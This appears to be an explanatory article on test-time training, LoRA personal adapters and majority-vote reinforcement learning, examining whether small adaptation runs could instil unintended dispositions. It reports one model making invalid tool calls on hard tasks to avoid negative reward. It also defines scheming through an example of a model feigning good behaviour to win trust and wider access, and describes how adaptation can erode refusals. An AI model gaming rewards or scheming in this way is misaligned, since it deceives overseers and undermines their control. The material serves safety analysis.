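# Test-time training and per-user weight updates as many small selection processes

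## What it means for a model's weights to change in use

Test-time training and per-user weight updates change a language model's weights after its release, while people are using it. For most assistants, a company trains a model once, tests it, and then serves the same weights to everyone. With test-time training, the software runs a few steps of training on a hard question before answering it, and may then discard the changes. With per-user updates, it might train a small add-on to the model on one customer's old emails and load it whenever that customer logs in.

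The *shared model* is the centrally trained starting point, and an *adaptation run* is a short episode of weight changes for one query, task or user. Adaptation runs usually happen with little or no human supervision, and a service with a million users could carry out many millions of them. It is an open question whether these runs could give a model unintended tendencies, including deliberate deception, or only bring out what the shared model already contains.

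### Weights, loss and a step of training

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. A current model has billions of them, mostly in large tables called matrices. The weights hold all of the model's knowledge and tendencies except what the input text supplies.

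Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a *loss*, a single number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. In text prediction, the loss is large if the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, and a *gradient step* moves all the trainable weights a little way in those directions. Building a model from scratch takes an enormous number of these steps, while an adaptation run may take a handful. Each step is based only on the loss for the examples used, but it also changes any other behaviour that depends on the same weights.

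Methods differ mainly in where the loss comes from. In supervised learning, somebody supplies the right answer. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes an add-on that turns AI-edited text back into a user's own style. Each training example pairs a machine-style version of a passage with the user's original, and the loss counts only the user's words. If it also counted the machine's words, the add-on would learn to imitate the style it is meant to remove.

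Self-supervised learning needs no one to supply answers because the text already contains them. The model predicts the next word, then checks its prediction against the text. In a method that NVIDIA calls TTT-E2E, a model keeps learning this way while it reads a long document, compressing the document into its weights.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and receives a score, called the reward, for each one. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model named Tab to suggest the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore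 better than showing nothing only when *p* is above 0.25. Training strengthens whatever in the model helps it show suggestions at the right times, without anyone programming it to estimate *p*.

Adaptation runs use all of these. Often no correct answer or user reaction is available, so the method uses a *pseudo-label*, an answer the model produces itself, such as the most common answer among several of its attempts.

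### LoRA and the size of a small change

Adjusting every weight for every user would mean storing a complete model per user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing an original matrix *W* and adding to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is the rank. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) writes a user's whole update as *sBA*, where the scaling factor *s* sets its strength.

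A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has two thin matrices of 8 × 4,096 weights each, for a total of 65,536, or 0.4% of the original. *Heirloom* (2026) gives figures for a whole model, Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough for a phone. At rank 16, the adapter has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes, while the model has 1.7 billion weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a LoRA adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook with one's own changes to a recipe.

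The comparison works for storage but can mislead about effects. The product *BA* is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it to *W* can change every entry at once. The low rank restricts the patterns in which the entries can change together, but it does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

A *personal adapter* is a LoRA adapter trained on one user's data, which the service loads whenever it answers that user. In *Heirloom*, a vendor first trains an adapter for a task on public examples, such as movie tags, and the user's phone then continues training it on the user's labelled history. One shared model can work with any number of personal adapters.

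### Context, notes and weights

An assistant can appear to learn about its user without any change to its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of adaptation by what adapts. At the first, information builds up in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and is lost when the session ends. At the second, the system writes to an external store, such as a memory file or a folder of instructions, and reads it back in later sessions. At the third, the system's own parameters change, which for a language model chiefly means its weights. Only the third level is the subject here.

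Suppose a user dislikes bullet points. If she says so in a conversation, the assistant avoids them until the conversation ends. If the assistant has a memory file, it can save her preference as a line of text and load it next time. If the service trains an adapter on drafts she has rewritten, the model starts writing in paragraphs without any instruction about bullet points in its input. She can read and delete the line in the memory file, but the adapter has no such line. She could discard the whole adapter, but she couldn't easily find out what else it had picked up from her drafts.

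The levels can be combined. Engram, a startup that trains models on an organization's own documents, gave agents a fixed set of notes and then used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters on tasks that required those notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 7 to 20 percentage points. A model trained once on the first version of its notes still beat an untrained one after edits totaling 23 million tokens. This suggests that the training mainly instilled a way of working with the notes rather than storing their content. Engram wanted this, but an unwanted way of working could presumably persist just as well.

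Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude fine-tuning that a user deliberately starts, since they are interested in systems that adapt by themselves. The distinction matters little for the weights, because a gradient step on the same data changes them in the same way whoever starts it.

### Signal, duration and audience

Any method of this kind can be classified by where its training signal comes from, how long the change lasts, and who receives the changed model. The signal may be a user's own writing, a click, a test that code must pass, or the model's own majority vote, and these can go wrong in very different ways. A flaw that lasts for only one query has little time to do damage or compound. Who receives the changed model determines how many people a bad run affects and whether anyone is in a position to test the result first.

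Cursor's coding agent, Composer, contrasts with the personal cases. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop in which the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, runs evaluations, and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

| Method | Training signal | How long the change lasts | Who gets the changed model |
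|---|---|---|---|
| Reading into weights (NVIDIA) | The document's own next words | While the model works on that document | Whoever supplied the document |
| Phone adapter (*Heirloom*) | The owner's labelled history | Until retraining; hard to carry over to a new shared model | One user |
| Workspace adapter (Engram) | Task accuracy, less a penalty for cost | Across later edits to the notes | One organization |
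| Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Users' responses to the model's work | Later versions build on it | Everyone who uses that model |

Composer is still trained centrally, but in quick rounds. There is one model at a time, and the company can examine each version. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that testing after every step is infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user.

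### Habits, goals and scheming

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as an assistant's tendency to ask before deleting files, whoever the user is and whatever the task. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word "propensities" and include refusal patterns and honesty among them.

*Selection* is the process by which training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the favoured behaviour. One example comes from Composer, a model that calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Its training pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them. Selection could produce this behaviour without any intent, though they describe it as deliberate. On hard tasks, each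 failed attempt with a valid call became a little less probable at the next update, while attempts with invalid calls were discarded without penalty, so their share grew. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

*Training gaming* is a narrower idea: a model behaves well in training because it is being trained, not because it values the behaviour. For example, a coding model might write thorough tests only when it recognizes that a grader is scoring its work. *Scheming* is training gaming in order to gain or keep power for later goals. The same model would be scheming if it wrote thorough tests so that its developers would trust it, leave its goals alone and give it wider access, which it planned to use for something they would have forbidden. Unlike a habit of broken tool calls, scheming requires the model to understand that it is in training, care about something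 beyond the present task, and expect good behaviour now to serve that end.

Losing a refusal habit is also different from acquiring a goal. A chatbot that declines to write a phishing email can usually write one, but central training has given it a habit of declining. An adaptation run that makes the model a little more compliant in general can wear that habit away. The model then writes the email for anyone who asks, but still keeps the books or plans the holiday exactly as before. A model with a goal of defrauding people would look for chances to do so while keeping the books, without being asked, and would try another method if one were blocked.

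Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish guardrail degradation, the erosion of a model's safety properties, from cross-contamination, in which changing one propensity inadvertently alters another. Their example of cross-contamination is a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. This side effect changed the model's disposition but did not give it a goal, since the model was not working towards goblins. Likewise, a rise in the *harmful-compliance rate*, a common measure of the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, is direct evidence that refusals have weakened but, taken alone, very weak evidence that the model has acquired a goal.

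### Where such methods are in use

As of December 2026, most of what users experience as an assistant's memory is still text. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Even Engram, which has a commercial reason to promote the alternative, calls text memory "the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge".

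Claims that deployed models never learn from use should be dated. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, online by January 2026, describes Claude and GPT models as frozen in use, with updates in separate, controlled phases. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post from 2026, states that no frontier model can learn in its weights. However, some models other than the leading labs' flagships were already learning from use. By October 2025, Cursor was running its Tab model on more than 400 million requests a day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Trajectory retrains models weekly and aims to update them every hour or at every interaction, according to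 MediaPost.

These are frequent updates to a model that many people use. Some customers also have their own weights, mostly when they order them. Google's Vertex AI platform lets businesses adapt Gemini models with LoRA, as Transformer notes, and Thinking Machines offers its Inkling model for fine-tuning through its Tinker service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). These customers choose the data and decide when to train, so this differs from an assistant that adapts unprompted.

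Engram is closer to that. Quartz (2026) reported that it launched in June 2026 with $98 million and with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as early partners. Its founders told the podcast of their investor Sequoia Capital, *Memory and Continual Learning*, that they train a model per team and see individual computers and phones as a later target. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, the work with Notion and Harvey was still in development in late August and the Microsoft 365 project was a pilot. Money is also going to other new labs, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, which Fortune (2026) describes as pursuing models that learn continuously.

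Automatic weight updates for individual users are still mostly a research topic. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that generates a new personal adapter as a user's preferences shift, and tests it on benchmarks and recorded streams of interactions. Training on the query or document at hand, as in NVIDIA's work, is at a similar stage. One obstacle is the cost of serving. Providers keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights in one batch, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that weights that differ between users break up the batch. Small adapters reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. It is hard to tell from outside how far the largest labs have gone in their own services. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found little transparency even about how often their deployed models change.

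## How test-time training updates a model

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write an adaptation run as a single operation. With its main settings spelled out, it is

*θ*′ = *T*(*θ*, *D*; *η*, *k*)

where *θ* stands for the weights before the run, *θ*′ for the weights after it, *D* for the adaptation data, *η* for the step size and *k* for the number of steps. Inside *T* there is usually nothing more exotic than an ordinary gradient step, repeated *k* times:

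*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; *D*)

The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss *L* changes with each weight. The model answers the query with the updated weights *θ*′, and the software usually restores the original weights *θ* afterward. If only a LoRA adapter was trained, unloading it restores *θ*.

*D* almost never contains the correct answer to the query, so the training loss is a stand-in for the loss on that answer. Let *g* be the gradient of the stand-in loss and *h* the gradient of the loss on the answer. A small step with learning rate *η* changes the loss on the answer by about −*η*(*g* · *h*), where *g* · *h* is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The step improves the answer if *g* · *h* is positive and makes it worse if *g* · *h* is negative. The same arithmetic applies to any other behaviour that depends on those weights, such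 as refusing a dangerous request, but nobody computes the corresponding gradient for refusals during the run.

### From image classifiers to language models

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of test-time training to locally weighted regression in the 1970s. This method fits a model to only the past cases nearest to a new one, then uses that model to make a prediction for the new case.

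The modern version comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted classifiers to handle pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new picture has no label, so they created one by rotating the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and training the network to predict the angle. This task shares the network's lower layers with the classification task, so learning about rotation changes the features that the classifier uses. The standard version takes ten training steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of one picture, classifies the picture, and discards the new weights.

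Test-time training raised average accuracy on video frames across seven classes to 45.2%, from 42.4% for a network that had learned both tasks but stayed fixed. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6%, while accuracy on airplanes did not change. Sun and colleagues point out that the rotation task is more meaningful for dogs than for airplanes, presumably because an airplane can appear at almost any tilt. They also proved that, for a simplified class of models, the method helps when the gradients of the two tasks agree.

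An online version of the method takes one gradient step per picture and carries the updated weights over to the next. On a stream of pictures with the same kind of corruption, it did better than the version that resets the weights after each picture. So developers had a reason from the start to skip the reset, and some of the language-model methods below skip it.

Text supplies its own labels, so it needs no rotation trick. Researchers were already updating language models on the text being processed, a method called dynamic evaluation that Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit to Mikolov and others.

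### Predicting the words of the prompt

The simplest rule for a language model is to train on the user's prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, do this with streams of unlabelled questions from specialist fields. For a prompt of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the average next-word loss is

*L*(*θ*; *x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; *θ*)

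Hu and colleagues minimize *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of this loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They give more weight to prompts with high perplexity, which improved the model more in their tests. To limit forgetting, they train only a LoRA adapter. They report an improvement of at least 20% over the unadapted models on specialist knowledge.

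Learning to predict a question does not obviously improve the answer. Hu and colleagues assume that the gradients for predicting the question and the answer point in broadly the same direction when the two are closely related. They tested this with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 400 batches of question-and-answer pairs, and the product *g* · *h* was zero or positive in 98.75% of cases. This is good direct evidence about answers to those questions, but not about other behaviours. Antonelli and colleagues found, for example, that training on a prompt can weaken refusals.

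The adapter also persists between queries. Hu and colleagues initialize it once and then update it on each batch, so all the earlier questions in the stream affect the model that answers a later one.

### Training on a few solved examples

Some tasks come with solved examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to seven example pairs that show a grid before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

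The usual approach puts the solved pairs in the prompt and hopes the model spots the rule. Akyürek and colleagues do that too, but first they turn the pairs into training data by leaving one out at a time. With four pairs, the model sees three of them and the "before" grid of the fourth, and learns to produce the fourth "after" grid:

*L* = −log *p*(*y*₄ | *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *x*₃, *y*₃, *x*₄; *θ*)

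The software holds out each pair in turn. It rotates, flips and recolours the grids to make more examples, up to 250 per puzzle. The loss also includes the "after" grids of the pairs shown to the model. The software then trains a LoRA adapter for that one puzzle, going through the examples twice in batches of two, for at most 250 steps. A hundred puzzles took about 12 hours on one A100 chip, about seven minutes each.

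Accuracy on ARC's public validation set rose from 18.3% to 47.1% with an 8-billion-weight model. The weight updates don't account for all of that gain, because the adapted system also took a vote over rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle. The comparison is cleaner on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, because there was no vote. With ten solved examples per task, accuracy was 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model was also trained on them.

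Training on the same examples one by one, without the others in view, reached only 51.5% accuracy, so most of the gain came from practice at using examples rather than from absorbing the ten answers. The gain also varied by task. Matching parentheses improved a great deal, but accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried one adapter for all tasks. On ARC, this solved 24% fewer puzzles than separate adapters, and they suggest that puzzles in the same format pulled the weights in conflicting directions. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shared adapter did better than the separate ones because training on many of those tasks improves results on others. Whether splitting training into small runs improves quality therefore depends on how the tasks interact.

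### Rewarding the majority answer

With no solved examples, a method can fall back on the model's own opinion. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, use a vote. For each question the model writes 64 solutions, and the software extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label *ŷ*. An attempt *y* then earns

*r*(*y*, *ŷ*) = 1 if its answer matches *ŷ*, and 0 otherwise

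and the weights move so as to raise the expected reward, using 32 of the 64 attempts:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η*∇E[*r*(*y*, *ŷ*)]

The sign is now a plus because the update is meant to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss. One run goes through a whole set of questions many times. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, training went through the set 80 times, and the average single-attempt score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

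A small example shows what such an update does. Suppose that a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called *logits*, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A wins the vote, so A earns 1 and the others earn 0, for an average reward of 0.6. For each logit, the expected gradient is the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

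- A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.24
- B: 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.18
- C: 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.06

With a step size of 1, the logits change by these amounts. Multiplying each old probability by *e* to the power of its change gives 0.763, 0.251 and 0.094. Dividing these by their total, 1.108, gives new probabilities of 0.689, 0.226 and 0.085.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the update is identical whether A or B is right. It raises the success rate of a single attempt from 60% to 69% if A is right, and lowers it from 30% to 23% if B is right. After five such steps, the probability of A is about 87% in either case.

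*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. The first is that an unlucky sample may produce a winner that isn't the model's most likely answer. In the example, B would tie or beat A less than 1% of the time with 64 votes, and even less often with more votes. The second is that the model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case more votes make the error more certain. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the second problem is a particular danger on complex problems, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that the vote discards any information in the less common answers.

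The scores rose so much because 92% of the individual rewards on AIME were correct, even though the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by how scattered the wrong answers were. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of all predictions, so when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong attempts still differed from it and correctly received no reward.

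I think that explanation is incomplete.

If a wrong answer to a question gets 17% of the votes, the right answer gets 5% and the rest are split among dozens of other wrong answers, then 78% of the rewards are correct, because those other answers rightly get no reward. But every attempt that does get a reward is wrong. A step like the one above raises the leading wrong answer to about 19% and slightly lowers the right one. The progress probably comes mainly from questions where the vote is right, and from any improvement on those that carries over to the rest.

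Training on one question must affect the answers to others, because the trained models beat the majority vote of the models they started from. On AMC, an easier competition, a model with 1.5 billion weights ended more than 20 points above its own initial majority score. That could never happen in the three-answer example, where A always stays in the lead. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can change the vote on another, and the software takes a new vote at every step. Scores also rose on benchmarks that were not part of the training run.

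These gains are consistent with training that mostly brings out what the shared model can already do. On MATH-500, a set of school and competition problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model initially scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for reasons other than mathematics, such as rambling until it runs out of space. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest level, with solutions averaging 624 tokens. The gains shrank from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails where the model lacks the necessary prior knowledge.

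Outside mathematics, the vote also affects how a model responds to harmful requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that it strengthens whichever response already dominates, refusal or compliance. One remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that checks answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote before it is rewarded.

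### Reinforcement learning on a checkable score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their method, TTT-Discover, for problems where a program can score every attempt. One of these problems was to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring software checks that a kernel gives correct results and times it. The reward is inversely proportional to the running time, or 0 if the kernel fails.

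The run uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. It consists of 50 steps of 512 attempts each, 25,600 in all, and costs about $500. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, which the software picks by a rule that favours high-scoring solutions but still allows neglected ones to be chosen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. Here only the best attempt matters, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues maximize

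*J* = log E[*e*^(*βR*)]

where *R* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose that four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2. If each counted in proportion to its reward, the best would carry 40% of the weight. With *β* = 2 it carries 71%.

The method produced a kernel that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past competition. It also lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question in number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Anyone can verify these results by timing the kernel and checking the construction behind the bound.

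On the kernel problem, updating the weights helped much only when new attempts could build on earlier ones. The full method, which combines training with reuse of earlier solutions, produced a kernel that ran in 1,203 microseconds. Reuse without training reached 2,061 microseconds. Training without reuse reached 5,274, barely better than the 5,352 from taking the best of 25,600 attempts by the unchanged model.

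A scoring program is much more reliable than a vote, but it checks only what it measures. The competition's organizers noted that the winning kernel stores some numbers at lower precision. The rules allowed this, though it could cause instability in full workloads. For a biology problem in the same study, Eric Sun of MIT cautioned that a better benchmark score might not lead to better biological insight. In both cases, the run selected for the score.

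The trained weights are no longer needed once the run ends. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one excellent solution, and the model that finds it may even perform poorly on average. *Evolving in Thought Space*, a follow-up from October 2026, changes even less of the system. It trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, not the much larger one that writes the solutions. Both methods need a program that scores solutions, which most requests to an assistant do not have.

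### Fast weights: memory or training?

Some architectures have weight updates built in. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes their *slow weights*, which stay fixed after central training, and their *fast weights*, which change as the model reads. In the most common design, a layer turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and takes a gradient step to make a small network *f* better at predicting the value from the key. The loss is ‖*f*(*key*) − *value*‖², the squared distance between prediction and value. To use what it has stored, the layer feeds another list of numbers, the query, through the updated *f*.

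Training a layer with fast weights involves two loops. The inner loop changes the fast weights while the model reads. The outer loop runs only during central training and adjusts the slow weights so that the inner updates help with the actual task. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) stresses that the two loops optimize different things, and that the fast weights return to their learned starting values between sequences. Akyürek and colleagues therefore treat such layers as a related but distinct use of the term "test-time training".

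There is good evidence that "training" is a misleading word for the key-and-value design. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, reasoned that if the inner loop really learned associations, learning them better should improve performance. But adding inner steps lowered the inner loss and made performance worse. They then retrained models from scratch with the inner gradient reversed, so every step made the fit worse. The language model did about as well as before, with a perplexity of 16.19 against 16.43.

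They explain this algebraically. If the last layer of *f* is linear, the output is the query multiplied by a running sum of key-and-value products. This is a form of linear attention, a standard way for a model to draw on earlier text. Reversing the gradient only flips a sign, and training adjusts the slow weights to flip it back. In these layers the inner loss selects for very little by itself, because central training determines what an inner step accomplishes.

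Liu and colleagues exclude end-to-end versions from this result, and those are harder to classify. The main example is TTT-E2E, the method for reading long documents into weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use plain next-word prediction as the inner loss. After each batch of *b* = 1,000 tokens, the model takes one step:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η*(1/*b*) Σ ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ᵢ₋₁)

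Here *W* stands for the trainable weights and *ℓ*ₜ for the loss on token *t*. Each step changes ordinary layers in the last quarter of the network, and a document of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 steps. Hu and colleagues apply nearly the same rule to prompts. The difference is the starting point *W*₀, which central training chooses to minimize the loss *after* the inner updates. This requires taking gradients of gradients.

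Tandon and colleagues used a toy model with no attention to measure how much that preparation matters. Inner updates helped only slightly when they started from conventionally trained weights, but when they started from weights prepared for updating, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. The inner rule was the same in both cases, so nearly all the benefit came from the central preparation. This supports the view that TTT-E2E is a memory whose design comes from central training.

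TTT-E2E retains the gist of a document but loses the details, much as ordinary training does. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention, yet it was slightly better at predicting text throughout the context. It also trains on its own output whenever that output fills a batch, so its mistakes can affect later updates.

In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) give an already released model some extra central training, then let it adapt to each prompt by solving a single regression problem, without gradient steps. The software adds the solution to existing weight matrices and restores them after the answer. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents, by 5.6 points. Ouyang, Cai and Hu note that the regression makes sense only because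 the extra training prepared the matrices for it. Akyürek and colleagues also prepared their ARC model, by fine-tuning it on synthetic puzzles, but they did not simulate the later updates during fine-tuning.

The distinction between memory and training therefore holds only to the extent that central training has covered the updated state. For TTT-E2E, the outer loop measured next-word prediction after updates on web text and books, but not whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after 128 steps on a hostile document. Because the updates are part of the model's normal operation, developers could test for this before release, and they could also add it to the outer loop. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) already changes the outer loop, though to reward memory that proves useful later in the text.

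The distinction also depends on the fast weights being reset. If a service saved them after each session and reloaded them for the same user, they would be close to a personal adapter, and the tests run before release would cover less and less of the behavior that user encounters.

### The update rules compared

The table lists typical settings from the studies above. The step count for solved examples applies to ARC, and the step count for majority voting comes from the runs by Khattar and colleagues.

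| Update rule | Source of signal | Usual number of steps | What is kept | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction (Sun and colleagues) | The picture itself | 10 per picture, or 1 in the online version | Nothing, or the weights in the online version | None |
| Next-word prediction on prompts (Hu and colleagues) | The prompts' own words | 1 per batch | The adapter, from batch to batch | None |
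| Solved examples (Akyürek and colleagues) | Answers supplied with the task | Up to 250 per task | The adapter, until the task is done | The supplied answers, but none for the new question |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | The model's most common answer | About 250 per question set | The weights, for the whole question set | None, unless a tool checks answers |
| Checkable score (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | A scoring program | 50 per problem | The best solution | The scoring program, then expert review |
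| End-to-end fast weights (Tandon and colleagues) | The text the model is reading | 1 per 1,000 tokens | Nothing once the text ends | Tests before release, with updates running |

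## How personal adapters are trained, stored and shared

Most recent designs for training, storing and loading a user's weight changes build on One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods, such as LoRA, train only a small number of weights.

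### One training run per user

Suppose a user has tagged a few dozen films. Her history consists of film descriptions, each with the tag she chose from a list of 15, such as "sci-fi", "twist ending" or "based on a book". The software turns each entry into a prompt *x*, which contains the question, the list of tags and the description, and treats her tag *y* as the correct answer. Training lowers the average of this loss over her history:

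*L*(Δ) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; *W* + Δ)

Here *W* stands for the shared weights, which stay frozen, and Δ for the changes her adapter makes to them.

Some histories contain no such answers. In one task, the model has to rewrite a sentence as a particular person's tweet, but the history holds only that person's old tweets, so OPPU trains on those by next-word prediction.

Tan and colleagues first train Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the same task with other people's data, and merge the result into its weights. These merged weights are *W*. This shared stage accounts for most of the improvement. In a later comparison, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reports movie-tag accuracy of 3.2% for the original model, 47.0% after the shared stage and 61.9% with personal adapters. Much of the first increase probably comes from learning to reply with a tag from the list.

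The personal run is short. It trains a rank-8 adapter with 4.19 million weights in two or three passes through the user's history. With the average history lengths and batch sizes that Tan and colleagues report, this takes about 40 gradient steps for movie tags and 960 for product ratings. Training 100 adapters one after another on their server took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes each.

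When the user asks for a new tag, the service loads her adapter beside the shared weights. For an input *v*, an adapted matrix *W* outputs *Wv* + *sBAv*. *W* is the same for everyone, so a server can compute *Wv* for many users in one batch and then add each user's own *sBAv*. The service can also put some of her past items in the prompt, and the two methods work best together. With a written profile and one past item in the prompt, accuracy on movie tags was 58.7% without the adapter and 64.8% with it.

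The gains are uneven. For news headlines, the adapter alone raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the user's real headline, only from 18.6 to 19.1 out of 100. Tan and colleagues also report that adapters work better than retrieval when a user's past items have little to do with the question. In predicting which paper a researcher would cite, adapters trained on the less relevant items were right 68.3% of the time, against 62.6% for retrieval. But that task has only 123 test questions, so the difference is seven answers. The movie result is much more reliable because it is based on 3,302 questions.

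In OPPU, selection acts separately on each user's adapter. Training strengthens whatever makes that user's past choices more probable, and the loss does not measure refusals, honesty or performance on other tasks. The benchmark would not detect changes in those either, because each person in it does only one task. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that biased personal data could lead to prejudiced answers.

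### Borrowing from other users' adapters

At two bytes per weight, an OPPU adapter for a 7-billion-weight model takes up 8.4 megabytes, so a million of them would need 8.4 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. *PLUME* (2026) nevertheless calls the storage and memory requirements of this approach prohibitive, and reports that OPPU's performance drops significantly at lower ranks. Adapters for larger models can take up far more space. Mind Lab, a research group that wants to build personal models on a very large scale, measured 1.69 gigabytes for a rank-16 adapter on a 30-billion-weight model, so a million of those would need 1.7 petabytes.

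Short histories are another problem, since ten tagged films don't give a training run much to learn from. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *MTA*, short for "merge-then-adapt". They group users by the similarity of their histories, choose the most active user in each group as an "anchor", and train an adapter on each anchor's data. For a new user, the software finds the two most similar anchors and merges their adapters, with weights in proportion to the similarity. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the merged change is

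Δ = 0.57Δ*ₐ* + 0.43Δ*ᵦ*

where Δ*ₐ* and Δ*ᵦ* are the two anchors' changes. The software freezes this result and trains a further adapter, typically of rank 4, on the new user's own examples.

Li and colleagues tested MTA on people with only 10 to 100 past items. MTA tagged 44.4% of films correctly, compared with 41.7% for OPPU. The small personal adapter reached 29.2% by itself and the merged adapters 36.1%, so both contributed. For headlines, the merged adapters, which come from other people, scored 23.7 by themselves, and adding the personal adapter raised this only to 24.0.

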